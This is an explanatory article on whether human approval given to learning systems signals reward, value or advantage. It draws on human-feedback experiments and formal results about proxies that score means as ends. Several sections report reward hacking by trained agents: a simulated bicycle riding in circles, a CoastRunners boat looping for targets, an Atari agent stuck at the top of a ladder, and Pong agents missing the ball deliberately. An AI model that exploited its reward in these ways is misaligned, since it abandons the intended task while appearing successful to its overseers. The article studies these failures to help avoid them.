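# Telling approval of means from approval of ends in feedback to learning systems

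## What an approval can mean: reward, value or advantage

People train many learning systems by judging what those systems do. Someone presses a button, gives a rating, marks a step as correct or picks the better of two options, and a training procedure adjusts the system to earn more of this approval. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. A person may approve of a step because it is good in itself or only because it leads to something good, and the recorded signal is the same in both cases.

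Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the problem with Alice, whose AI assistant learns her likes and dislikes by watching her choices. Offered ice cream or vegetables, Alice takes the vegetables. She may enjoy them more, or she may hate the taste but believe they will help her stay healthy. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook them more often. If she chose them for her health, it would do better to find her a healthier ice cream. An assistant that wrongly infers she enjoys vegetables could keep serving her food she dislikes, perhaps fried in butter, because it has not learned that she chose them for her health.

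A terminal goal, or end, is something Alice wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal, or means, is something she wants only because it leads to something else she wants. A rough test is whether she would still want the means if she could get the end without it, for example whether she would still order the vegetables if a pill did the same for her health. The labels can be relative. *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a student who studies purely to qualify for a profession, so that good grades are the means and the job is the end, but the job may itself serve some higher goal. The entry also says that nobody knows whether human ends separate cleanly from human means. Most technical work still assumes that the person has some true set of ends, which the learner can't see.

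### Reward and what comes after it

The ends in chess are easy to write down. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), assign a reward of 1 to a winning position, −1 to a losing position and 0 to every other position. The player protects the queen only to the extent that it helps to win, so keeping the queen earns no reward in itself.

A state is the situation the learner is in, here a position on the board. An action is a move it can make, and a policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. The reward is a number for how good a state or step is in itself. The return is the sum of rewards over time, and researchers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 0.9 times as much, and a reward two steps later for 0.81 times as much.

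Value is the return that the learner can expect from a state onward. A position with an extra queen has a reward of 0 and, for a decent player, a value not far from 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines advantage as the benefit of taking a particular action now and then following a given policy, compared with following that policy from the start. Advantage can be positive or negative.

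Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences over behaviour that the rewards express. Changing the rewards in chess to 10 for a win and −10 for a loss would not change the best way to play. Similarly, if a program stores a thumbs-up as +1, the learner has no instruction for using that number until someone decides what quantity it stands for.

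Outside chess, people can rarely write down their true reward, so the learner optimises a proxy reward that is either written by hand or learned from data. A learned proxy usually comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgements to output numerical rewards.

### One thumbs-up in a corridor

A very small example is enough to pull reward, value and advantage apart. A corridor has three squares in a row, s0, s1 and s2, with a goal just beyond s2. Entering the goal pays 1 and ends the task. Every other step pays 0. On each turn the learner can step forward, stay or step back, and the discount factor is 0.9. (Murphy works through a near-identical corridor.)

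The best policy is to walk forward. The next step from s2 gives a reward of 1, so s2 has a value of 1. The reward is one step further from s1, so its value is 0.9, and the value of s0 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. These three squares give no reward themselves, so their values come entirely from the reward at the goal.

At s1, stepping forward gets the learner 0 and lands it on a square worth 1, so the action is worth 0.9 after discounting. Staying gets it 0 and leaves it on a square worth 0.9, so that action is worth 0.81. Stepping back is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Each action's advantage is its value minus the value of s1, which is 0.9.

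| Action at s1 | Reward | Value of the action | Advantage over the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Stay | 0 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| Step back | 0 | 0.729 | −0.171 |

The zero in the top right corner is the highest possible advantage, since no action can do better than the best policy. The other advantages depend on later rewards being discounted. With a discount factor of 1, as Murphy notes, every action in such a corridor is worth 1, because the learner can always reach the goal later and the delay doesn't reduce the reward.

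Suppose a person watches the learner step forward from s1 and gives a thumbs-up. What has the learner found out?

If approval is reward, the learner has found out that moving from s1 to s2 is good in itself. It should record a positive reward for that step, where the true reward is 0, expect the same reward every time it repeats the step, and add it to the reward for reaching the goal.

If approval is value, the thumbs-up means that the step has good prospects, with a value of 0.9 in this case. That figure already includes the reward for reaching the goal, so adding it to later approvals would count the same reward several times. The learner should instead compare actions and take the one with the highest approval. But staying has a value of 0.81 and stepping back has a value of 0.729, so a person who approved of whatever had good prospects would approve of all three actions, only slightly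 less strongly for the wrong ones. A bare thumbs-up doesn't show that difference, so the learner would need graded ratings or comparisons.

If approval is advantage, the person means that the step was a good decision compared with some alternative policy, and the meaning depends on which policy that is. Compared with the best policy, stepping forward scores 0, so the thumbs-up means only that the step wasn't a mistake. Compared with the learner's current policy, the advantage can be positive. If the learner flips a fair coin at every square to decide whether to step forward or stay put, s1 has a value of about 0.74 and stepping forward from it is worth about 0.82, an advantage of roughly +0.07. Once the learner always walks forward, the advantage of the same step drops to 0. A trainer who approves in this way would gradually stop approving of the step as the learner improved, even though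 the step had become no worse.

Researchers have built methods on each of these interpretations. *APPLE* (2021), a paper on robot navigation, describes the COACH framework as taking feedback as advantage relative to the current policy, says the older TAMER framework can be thought of as taking it as value, and notes that other methods take it directly as reward. Other papers group the methods differently. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) uses only two groups, reward-like and value-like. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places TAMER among methods that replace the task's reward, because the learner maximises predicted human approval instead. Yet that survey also describes the central theoretical contribution of this family of methods as recognising that human feedback is not a reward in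 the technical sense. Experiments are needed to test which interpretation fits how people actually give feedback.

### Fitting a reward model to choices

Much of the data comes as choices between two stretches of behaviour, and the usual way of learning from them goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed a person two clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The person picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare. A reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the sum of those numbers is the clip's partial return, which leaves out everything that happens after the clip ends. Writing R₁ and R₂ for the two sums, the model's predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is a logistic function of the difference:

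P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Equal sums give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 2 about 88%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' points to predict who wins. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the probability of those choices shrinks. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to collect as much of the predicted reward as it can.

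Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) write in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that partial return is still the most common assumption in this kind of work. It treats a choice as a report about reward. In the corridor, suppose two one-step clips start at s1, and the learner walks forward in one and stays in the other. The true reward is 0 in both, so the formula predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either. But someone who wants the learner to reach the goal would presumably choose the forward clip.

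Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give a more vivid example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape lowers the reward in the second, while the crash in the first has not happened yet.

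Their alternative replaces partial return with regret, which is the expected return that a stretch of behaviour gives up compared with the best behaviour. It equals the sum of the behaviour's advantages with the sign reversed. Walking forward from s1 has a regret of 0 and staying has a regret of 0.09, so the logistic formula predicts that the person will prefer the forward clip about 52% of the time. If the reward at the goal were 50 instead of 1, the regret of staying would be 4.5 and the person would prefer the forward clip about 99% of the time. The scale of the rewards therefore also sets how reliably the person picks the better clip. Regret depends on expected return rather than luck, so buying a lottery ticket that happens to win still counts as a poor decision, because tickets lose money on average.

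Choices can also reflect value. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the person's estimate of the value of the state where the clip ends. The forward clip ends on a square worth 1 and the other on a square worth 0.9, so the forward clip scores higher, provided the person understands the corridor correctly. In their chess example, a person may keep choosing the clip in which the opponent's queen is captured, but the learner should still conclude that the person wants to win, and wants the queen captured only as far as that helps.

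The fitting procedure is the same whether people choose by reward or by advantage. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) write the logistic formula with an unspecified quantity summed over the steps of each clip. The fitted numbers approximate whichever quantity people chose by, but the recorded choices don't indicate which one that was. If the numbers are rewards, the learner has to plan to find the policy that collects the most reward over time, whereas if they are advantages, it only has to take the highest-scoring action in its current state.

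These distinctions sometimes make little difference. At s2, the step into the goal has a reward of 1 and a value of 1 because nothing comes after it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most training of language models on human preferences similarly treats a response as a single decision, which largely removes the differences between the models of choice. Those differences return when a system works through many steps and people judge it along the way.

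### Two ways a means can become a learned end

A learner can come to pursue a means as if it were an end in two different ways, and the corridor shows both.

One error is to give s2 a reward of its own in the proxy, say 0.5, although the person cares only about the goal. Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward and value, because the proxy rewards the learner for reaching a state that is good only for what it can lead to. The learner may optimise this reward perfectly well, but it is the wrong reward, and how much damage follows depends on the environment.

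The other way can occur even when the proxy reward is exactly right, with 1 for the goal and 0 for everything else. In training the goal always lay just past s2, so a policy of heading for s2 and carrying on earned the same as a policy of heading for the goal, and training could have produced either. Only a change in the corridor would distinguish them. Psychologists use the same test on rats, as Abel and Ho describe. They move the water in a maze, and if the rat stops going to the old spot, they take that as evidence of a goal rather than a habit. The AI Alignment Forum entry offers evolution as a parallel. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, and it produced people who want friendship, status and the satisfaction of their curiosity for their own sake, and who mostly don't aim to spread their genes.

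The two faults need different repairs but can produce the same behavior. Correcting the proxy's score for s2 removes the scoring error, but if the policy heads for s2 regardless, there is nothing in the reward to correct. If an engineer moves the goal to the far end of the corridor and the learner still walks to s2, the engineer has to check the proxy's score for that square to know which fault to fix, and may find that the system has both.

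## What people's approvals respond to

A thumbs-up could stand for reward, value or advantage. To find out which one people mean, researchers have mostly asked volunteers to train a simulated dog or robot and recorded what the volunteers praised.

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, describes an early experiment of this kind, which used a video game called Sophie's Kitchen. Eighteen people taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake by mixing flour and eggs in a bowl, moving the batter to a tray and putting the tray in the oven. They could teach only by using the mouse to send messages between −1 and +1, which the learning algorithm treated as rewards. They could also click on an object to show that a message was about it, but the algorithm ignored these clicks.

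The instructions described the messages as feedback, so a message about an object should have concerned something Sophie had just done with it. Yet for 8 of the 18 players, fewer than half of these messages were about the last object Sophie had used. Fifteen players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of her. Leaving an empty bowl or tray there does not help bake a cake, so Thomaz and colleagues concluded that the players were using rewards to tell Sophie what to pick up next.

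Players also praised more than they blamed, with 69.8% of their messages positive on average. Most did so even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing the task properly. Several said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from praise. They may also have stopped sending negative messages because Sophie didn't visibly react to them. Some of the praise was therefore probably meant more as encouragement than as a judgement of the step.

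### Praise on the garden path

Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), tested more directly whether people use approval as reward. Their virtual dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of tiles and should reach a house at the top right by going up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are a garden, which the dog must avoid.

Thirty-nine workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watched 24 different dogs take one step each. Together the steps covered every possible move from every tile. The workers responded to each step using a slider that ran from −1 (a mild electric shock) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to +1 (treats).

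The researchers then added up each person's responses along a loop that never reaches the house. The dog walks up, up and right along the path, then down twice through the garden and left to where it started. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A loop like this, which returns to its start with a net gain in feedback, is called a positive cycle. A dog that wanted as much approval as possible, and cared enough about later approval, would keep walking round the loop instead of going home.

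People who wanted the dog in the house probably did not mean these responses as rewards to be added up. They praised the dog for getting closer to the house more than they punished it for moving away, so the total around a loop was positive. This total also counts against the idea that people scored each step by how much closer it brought the dog to the house. Those scores would add up to zero around any loop, because the dog would lose on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

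When asked, 35 of the 39 people said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so most of them probably did not think that a scolding would bother a dog much more than praise would please it. In a longer paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed the same data, using each person's own answers about what dogs prefer to decide whether a loop was worth walking. They checked five loops, and again 36 of the 39 people had produced at least one positive loop.

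Another worry was that the slider mixed two kinds of response. A shock or a biscuit is an obvious incentive, while scolding and praise are closer to speech. Ho and colleagues gave 40 new people a scale with only physical responses (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and another 40 a scale with only verbal ones. Positive cycles appeared for 36 people on the physical scale and 35 on the verbal one.

### Correct steps and permitted tiles

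Most people taught in one of two styles, which the averages don't show. In 2015, Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people by their patterns of response and found two clusters of 17 people each, with 5 people in neither. People in one cluster praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones, so their approval showed whether the action matched the behaviour they wanted.

The other 17 did what the researchers call state training. They praised the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the door, and punished it for stepping into the garden. The 2019 analysis used a different measure of similarity between people and put 15 in the correctness group, 16 in the state-training group and 8 elsewhere. Which group a person falls into therefore depends partly on the measure, but both analyses found both styles. Only one person in the original analysis gave feedback that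 would suit a dog trying to maximise its rewards.

State training would mislead almost any learner. If the dog takes praise as a sign that its action was correct, it learns that walking back down the path is right. If it takes praise as reward, it can step back and forth between two adjacent path tiles indefinitely, gaining 1 per round trip at +0.5 a step.

Most of these people probably understood the task, though some may not have. Before training, the researchers asked everyone to describe what the dog should learn, and only 5 of the 17 left out going to the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that state trainers may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole route, or may have assumed that it could tell path tiles from garden tiles. In both cases the praise is for a means. The punishments may be for an end, because a dog owner could well mind trampled flowers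 for their own sake. So one person's feedback in one short session can mix means and ends.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, imagine two cases that show how approval of means and approval of ends can look alike. Maria, a toddler, is struggling to open a box. Her mother smiles at her efforts and leaves, and Maria keeps trying until the box opens. Allen's mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. Allen doesn't care for them at first, but he keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading his work because he now finds them satisfying. A learner that only wanted praise would stop once the praise stopped. Maria treats the smile as a sign that her effort is bringing her closer to opening the box, while Allen has come to want clear sentences for their own sake.

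### The same step after different histories

If approval only marked a step as correct, it should stay the same as the learner improves. In another experiment in 2015, Ho and colleagues scripted the moves of a single dog and had 37 people train it over eight "game days". The dog improved over the first five days, behaved perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and walked the loop through the garden on the eighth. The loop still earned a positive total from 24 of the 37 people, and the average total was +0.67, about half what it had been for isolated steps.

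The 2019 paper extended this to 41 people and seven perfect days in a row. By then the average for the loop was down to +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Praise for correct steps along the path had also faded but had not disappeared, with an estimated average of +0.43 on the day of the loop, compared with +0.65 after the shorter run.

Praise would fade in this way if people approved of actions for their advantage over the learner's current policy, but it might also fade because people get tired. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, avoided this ambiguity by having everyone judge the same step at the same point in training.

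The researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task and showed an example of its behavior. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved this way in the first two rounds of training. In the third, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the workers' feedback on its first step, on a scale from −50 to +50.

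| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The step belonged to a needless detour in all three cases, so a teacher who praised only correct steps should never have praised it. People tended to praise it when it improved on what the dog had done before. Responses also varied between people. In the group with bad dogs, the mean score was well below the median, so a minority must have scored the step much lower than the rest.

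MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that advantage is a good model of human feedback, and they built the COACH algorithm on it. The feedback they collected fits the model only roughly. An alright dog that takes its usual detour is doing no better or worse than its current policy, so its advantage is 0, yet people gave it an average of −18.3. A good dog that switches to the detour has become worse and should have received the harshest feedback, but its average was slightly milder than the alright dog's, though the difference was not statistically significant. Teachers of the alright dog had already watched it make the same detour twice despite their feedback, and they may have lost patience.

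To judge improvement, people also have to notice it. In the eight-day experiment, people's daily ratings of the dog's ability closely followed its scripted ability, with an average correlation of 0.95 in the 2019 analysis. Their ratings of its improvement followed the true changes much less closely, at 0.44, although the 2015 paper reported 0.85.

The dogs in the earlier studies followed a script. Ho and colleagues then ran three studies, each with 180 people, in which the dog, or in one study a cartoon child, did learn from the feedback. Some of these learners treated approval as reward to maximise, and others treated it as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path. They were much more successful at getting the learners that treated approval as evidence to finish the task, while the reward maximisers often kept collecting praise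 on the path and never finished.

People in these experiments adjusted their approval to how skilled the learner seemed, but not to how it interpreted approval. They didn't cut their praise for intermediate steps any further when the learner was exploiting it. A simulated teacher that reserved its large reward for arriving at the house, and punished backward steps and trespassing, succeeded with every type of learner, so the task itself was teachable.

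### Choices between stretches of driving

In 2022 Knox and colleagues tested whether partial return or regret better predicts people's choices between clips. The clips came from a game in which a delivery van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 to the score, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. An ordinary move subtracts 1, a move onto brick subtracts 2, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1.

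The researchers described these amounts to Mechanical Turk workers as dollars and let the workers drive the van. They then showed each worker 40 to 50 pairs of short clips and asked which clip in each pair they preferred. After dropping people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

They measured each theory's error in predicting the choices by cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, which is roughly like giving each recorded choice a probability of 54% under partial return and 57% under regret. Neither theory fits closely, but people could also answer that two clips were equally good, and no theory can do better than 0.69 on those answers.

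In a second check, which is easier to interpret, the researchers took pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return and looked at how much the van's prospects changed between the start and end of each clip. People's choices still followed that change, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3, so they were considering the van's prospects as well as the money it made or lost during the clip.

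When the researchers learned rewards from roughly 20 to 90 human choices, assuming regret produced near-optimal driving more often than assuming partial return. With about 180 choices or more, both assumptions always did. The comparison gave partial return an advantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of choices solely to improve its results. Without that batch, the rewards learned by assuming partial return led to worse driving than moving at random.

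Every move in the game had a predictable result, so the data cannot show whether people judged the quality of the driver's decisions or how things turned out. When nothing is left to chance, regret is just the expected return lost between the start and end of a clip, and both ways of judging lead to the same choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added tunnels that send the van to a random exit, so a good decision can end badly. They hoped to draw attention to outcomes by asking ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", but this moved choices significantly towards regret compared with a neutral question.

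Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had more success in the version without tunnels. Asking nine people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted their choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift towards regret, possibly because people's choices were already close to what regret predicts. In another experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate partial return and then had them judge clips from a new game. Those people still matched partial return less closely than untrained people matched regret.

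With nine or ten people in a group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but they suggest that what an approval means depends partly on the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose collecting separate sets of choices under different readings, since preferences about outcomes and preferences about decisions contain different information. Separate sets would be more useful to a learner trying to tell ends from means than more answers to "Which do you prefer?"

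### What the readings leave unexplained

The most consistent finding across the experiments is that people's approvals reflect judgements about consequences. People praised steps that achieved nothing by themselves, and they chose between clips partly by where the van ended up. It is therefore a mistake to treat most participants' approvals purely as reward.

No other reading fits everyone. About half of the dog trainers marked steps as correct or incorrect, and about half responded to the type of tile. Feedback that depends on the learner's history resembles advantage, but the amounts don't match exactly. There is also some evidence that people report value. In the eight-day experiment, people gave more praise for correct steps nearer the house, as expected if they were reporting value and preferred the dog to arrive sooner. In the longer version with 41 people, this difference was not statistically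 significant.

All of this evidence comes from small games in which the researchers told people the goal. The results are easy to interpret because everyone knows that the house is the end and the path is the means, but this setup removes the uncertainty that people may have about their own goals. The garden-path task required people to respond to every step before it would continue, which may have produced praise that a real dog owner wouldn't bother to give. The garden-path and policy-dependence experiments also share two authors and a similar design, so they are not fully independent. This makes the evidence from the driving game more valuable, because a different team found the same attention to consequences with a different kind of feedback.

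### Raters of language models

People who rate the answers of language models have a less well-defined task. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of the ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) don't express a preference at all. It draws on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they didn't hold, or made them up on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. The paper accepts that raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. It is mainly concerned with questions about values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

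Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from two existing sets of ratings. This reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were only random noise, removing these raters should not have moved the averages so far.

Some raters also consider how their rating will affect the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed that a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Like the player who rewards an empty bowl, these people use approval to teach the system, so a reward model that treats their approval as a liking for that particular answer is inaccurate.

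Even sincere and consistent raters may judge different things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third. Someone who always takes it to mean informative will give the same rating when asked again, so a consistency test won't reveal the difference. Finding it requires comparing how groups of raters respond to the same items, or asking raters what they took the word to mean.

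## What goes wrong when a means is scored as an end

The argument that a learner does harm by scoring a means as an end has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's approval of a step partly expresses its value.
2. The learner takes the approval as reward.
3. The learner can return to the means again and again, but can reach the end only once or only rarely.
4. The learner therefore collects more by staying at the means than by going on to the end.

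The conclusion also assumes a learner that adds up reward over a long time and maximises the total well enough to find the loop. In the dog-training experiments, most people's praise added up to a gain around a loop that never reached the house, which supports the idea that approval expresses value.

### Paying for progress

The corridor shows how large a payment has to be before it does damage. Suppose a trainer adds a bonus b for every forward step, including the last one into the goal, and neither pays nor charges for stepping back. A learner at s2 can finish, which earns 1 + b. It can also shuttle, stepping back for nothing and forward again for b, for as long as it likes. With a discount factor of γ, the bonuses from shuttling are worth

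γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb / (1 − γ²)

At a discount factor of 0.9, this comes to about 4.74b, which is more than 1 + b when b exceeds about 0.27. At 0.99, it comes to about 49.7b, so b only needs to be just over 0.02. A trainer could easily think such a bonus harmless next to a reward of 1 for the goal. Counting later rewards more heavily makes the problem worse, because the learner can collect the bonus repeatedly but is rewarded for the goal only once. If the discount factor is below about 0.62, shuttling never earns more than entering the goal, however large the bonus, because the step into the goal earns the bonus too and earns it sooner.

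Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem with a simulated bicycle that had to learn to balance and then ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. Slides from a University of Toronto course quote their description of what happened: the bicycle rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the way back. (Some retellings, including the one by Marklund and colleagues, have it circling the goal.)

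OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players.

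OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. That might have worked if people had judged the behavior as a whole, but praise for each target hit would have recreated the score that caused it.

People wrote the rewards for the bicycle and the boat by hand, so these cases are evidence of how a learner responds to a reward it can collect repeatedly, but not of whether human approval creates such rewards. They also involve a particular kind of bonus. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces well-known bugs of this sort to bonuses that are not potential-based, meaning they do not equal the change in some score assigned to states.

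### The agent on the ladder

The best-known example with a learned reward comes from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games with a reward model fitted to choices between clips about 1.7 seconds long. They then froze the reward model from their most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In three games, Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, the predicted reward rose during training while the agent's real score collapsed.

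In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a video in which the new agent's predicted reward is high as it climbs the ladder. The agent then stays at the top and never continues through the game.

Van Roy's lecture notes credit this example to the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and say that people supplied the choices. The credit seems to be a mistake, because Ibarz and colleagues list Montezuma's Revenge among three games that they added to the earlier set. Who supplied the choices matters more. In most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, a program chose between the clips using the game's own score. They had only one run per game with human choices, so a reward model picked as the best of several runs almost certainly learned from the program.

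If so, nobody approved of the ladder as a means to the key. The choices reflected reward, and the reward model still gave a high score to a state that was only on the way to reward. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loophole to imprecise timing in their reward models, which matched the true score better over long stretches of play than over short ones. This is probably because a clip in which the agent scores also contains the moments just before, and a choice between whole clips doesn't show which moment earned the points. The ladder is therefore good evidence that a learner will linger at a means that is scored too high, but it reveals little about human approval.

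The same paper has better evidence about approval in its runs with human choices. The researchers told the contractors who made these choices to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout the contractors gave hitting the ball priority over scoring points. The resulting reward model sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball on purpose and get an easy hit when play restarted. Hitting the ball is a means to scoring points, but the agent gave up points to hit it more often.

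In another case, the person preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues report that this produced "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

People can correct some of these faults as they appear. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was no longer being updated, so *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) recommends feedback throughout training to let people spot exploits and mark them down. But the contractors gave feedback throughout training, with new choices about every six hours, and the reward pits still formed. More feedback helps if people dislike what they see, but if they keep approving of every hit in Pong, it confirms the score the reward model already gives to hits.

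### How little conflation is enough

The bonuses in these examples were fairly large. In a paper published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, Marklund and colleagues ask what happens when a proxy reward is almost right.

Their example is a task that never ends, so they judge a policy by its average reward per step. Value has to be redefined to suit. The value of a state is now the expected total, over all later steps, of the reward minus the best policy's average, assuming that the learner follows the best policy from there. Writing r for the true reward, V for this value and r̂ for the proxy, they say that the proxy conflates reward and value if

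c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

for some positive number c, some number k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The numbers c and k are there because stretching or shifting all the rewards together doesn't change which policy is best. β is the degree of conflation. At β = 0.1 the proxy is nine parts reward to one part value, and at β = 1 it is all value.

The example has three states and two actions, move and stay:

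- In the common state the reward is 0. Moving takes the learner to the means with a small probability ε, and otherwise it remains where it is.
- At the means the reward is −1. The learner can stay there or move on to the end.
- At the end the reward is a large number M, and the learner then returns to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a learner that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. Each round averages 102 steps and yields a net reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step, the best possible average. Relative to the common state, the end has a value of 19.8, its reward of 20 less the average of 0.19 for the step spent there. The means has a value of 18.6, because the learner loses 1 and uses another step before reaching the end.

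The proxy now includes some of that value. In the table, the common state has a proxy reward of 0, which the definition allows.

| Degree of conflation β | Proxy reward at the means | Proxy reward at the end | Proxy per step, always moving | Proxy per step, staying at the means | True reward per step after optimising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true reward) | −1.00 | 20.00 | 0.19 | −1.00 | 0.19 |
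| 0.05 | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| 0.07 | 0.37 | 19.99 | 0.20 | 0.37 | −1 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.21 | 0.96 | −1 |
| 1 (all value) | 18.63 | 19.81 | 0.38 | 18.63 | −1 |

When β is above about 0.06, the learner maximizes the proxy by going to the means and staying there, which earns a true reward of −1 on every step. Marklund and colleagues call this severe misalignment. No policy can do worse, and a learner that never left the common state would earn 0.

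The learner can spend every step at the means, but at most one step in 102 at the end. This is a problem even at β = 0.07, where the proxy still scores the end more than fifty times as high as the means and someone who inspected the scores might well conclude that the priorities were right.

For large M and small ε, the tipping point is close to 1/M + ε, which is 0.06 here. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, it would be about 0.002. This is the idea behind the first theorem of Marklund and colleagues, which says that for any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, every policy that is best by the proxy earns −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof assumes M above 9/β² and ε below β/3, which is stricter than necessary. For β = 0.1, it assumes M above 900, while the table shows the same failure at M = 20.

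A β of 0.06 is enough to give a bonus to a state that should carry a penalty. The means has a value so far above its reward that this much conflation raises its score from −1 to about 0.18. The change is slight only in comparison with the 20 at the end.

### Getting value from people's choices

The first theorem assumes a conflated proxy, and the second shows how ordinary reward learning can produce one. The second theorem assumes that people choose between clips by bootstrapped return, which includes the value of the state where each clip ends, while the learner fits a reward model as if they chose by partial return.

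Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state. The reward of that state appears in both clips and cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states where the clips end. The learner models the choice using the difference in proxy reward between those same two states. With unlimited data, it matches people's choices exactly by making every difference in proxy reward equal to the difference in value. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain of others, the proxy is value plus a constant, and the degree of conflation is 1.

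The proof in Marklund and colleagues' extended version holds for any value the person assigns to each state, so it also covers people who are wrong about where a step leads, and the reward model would learn their mistakes as rewards.

Their third theorem combines these two results. If the learner gets its proxy from such choices in the three-state example, the best policy by the proxy earns −1 whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²). For ε = 0.01, that means an M above about 1.01. The end is worth pursuing only if M is above 1, so the learner gets stuck in nearly every version of this example where it should pursue the end. It can also get stuck when the end is easier to reach. At ε = 0.5, an M of 2.4 is enough.

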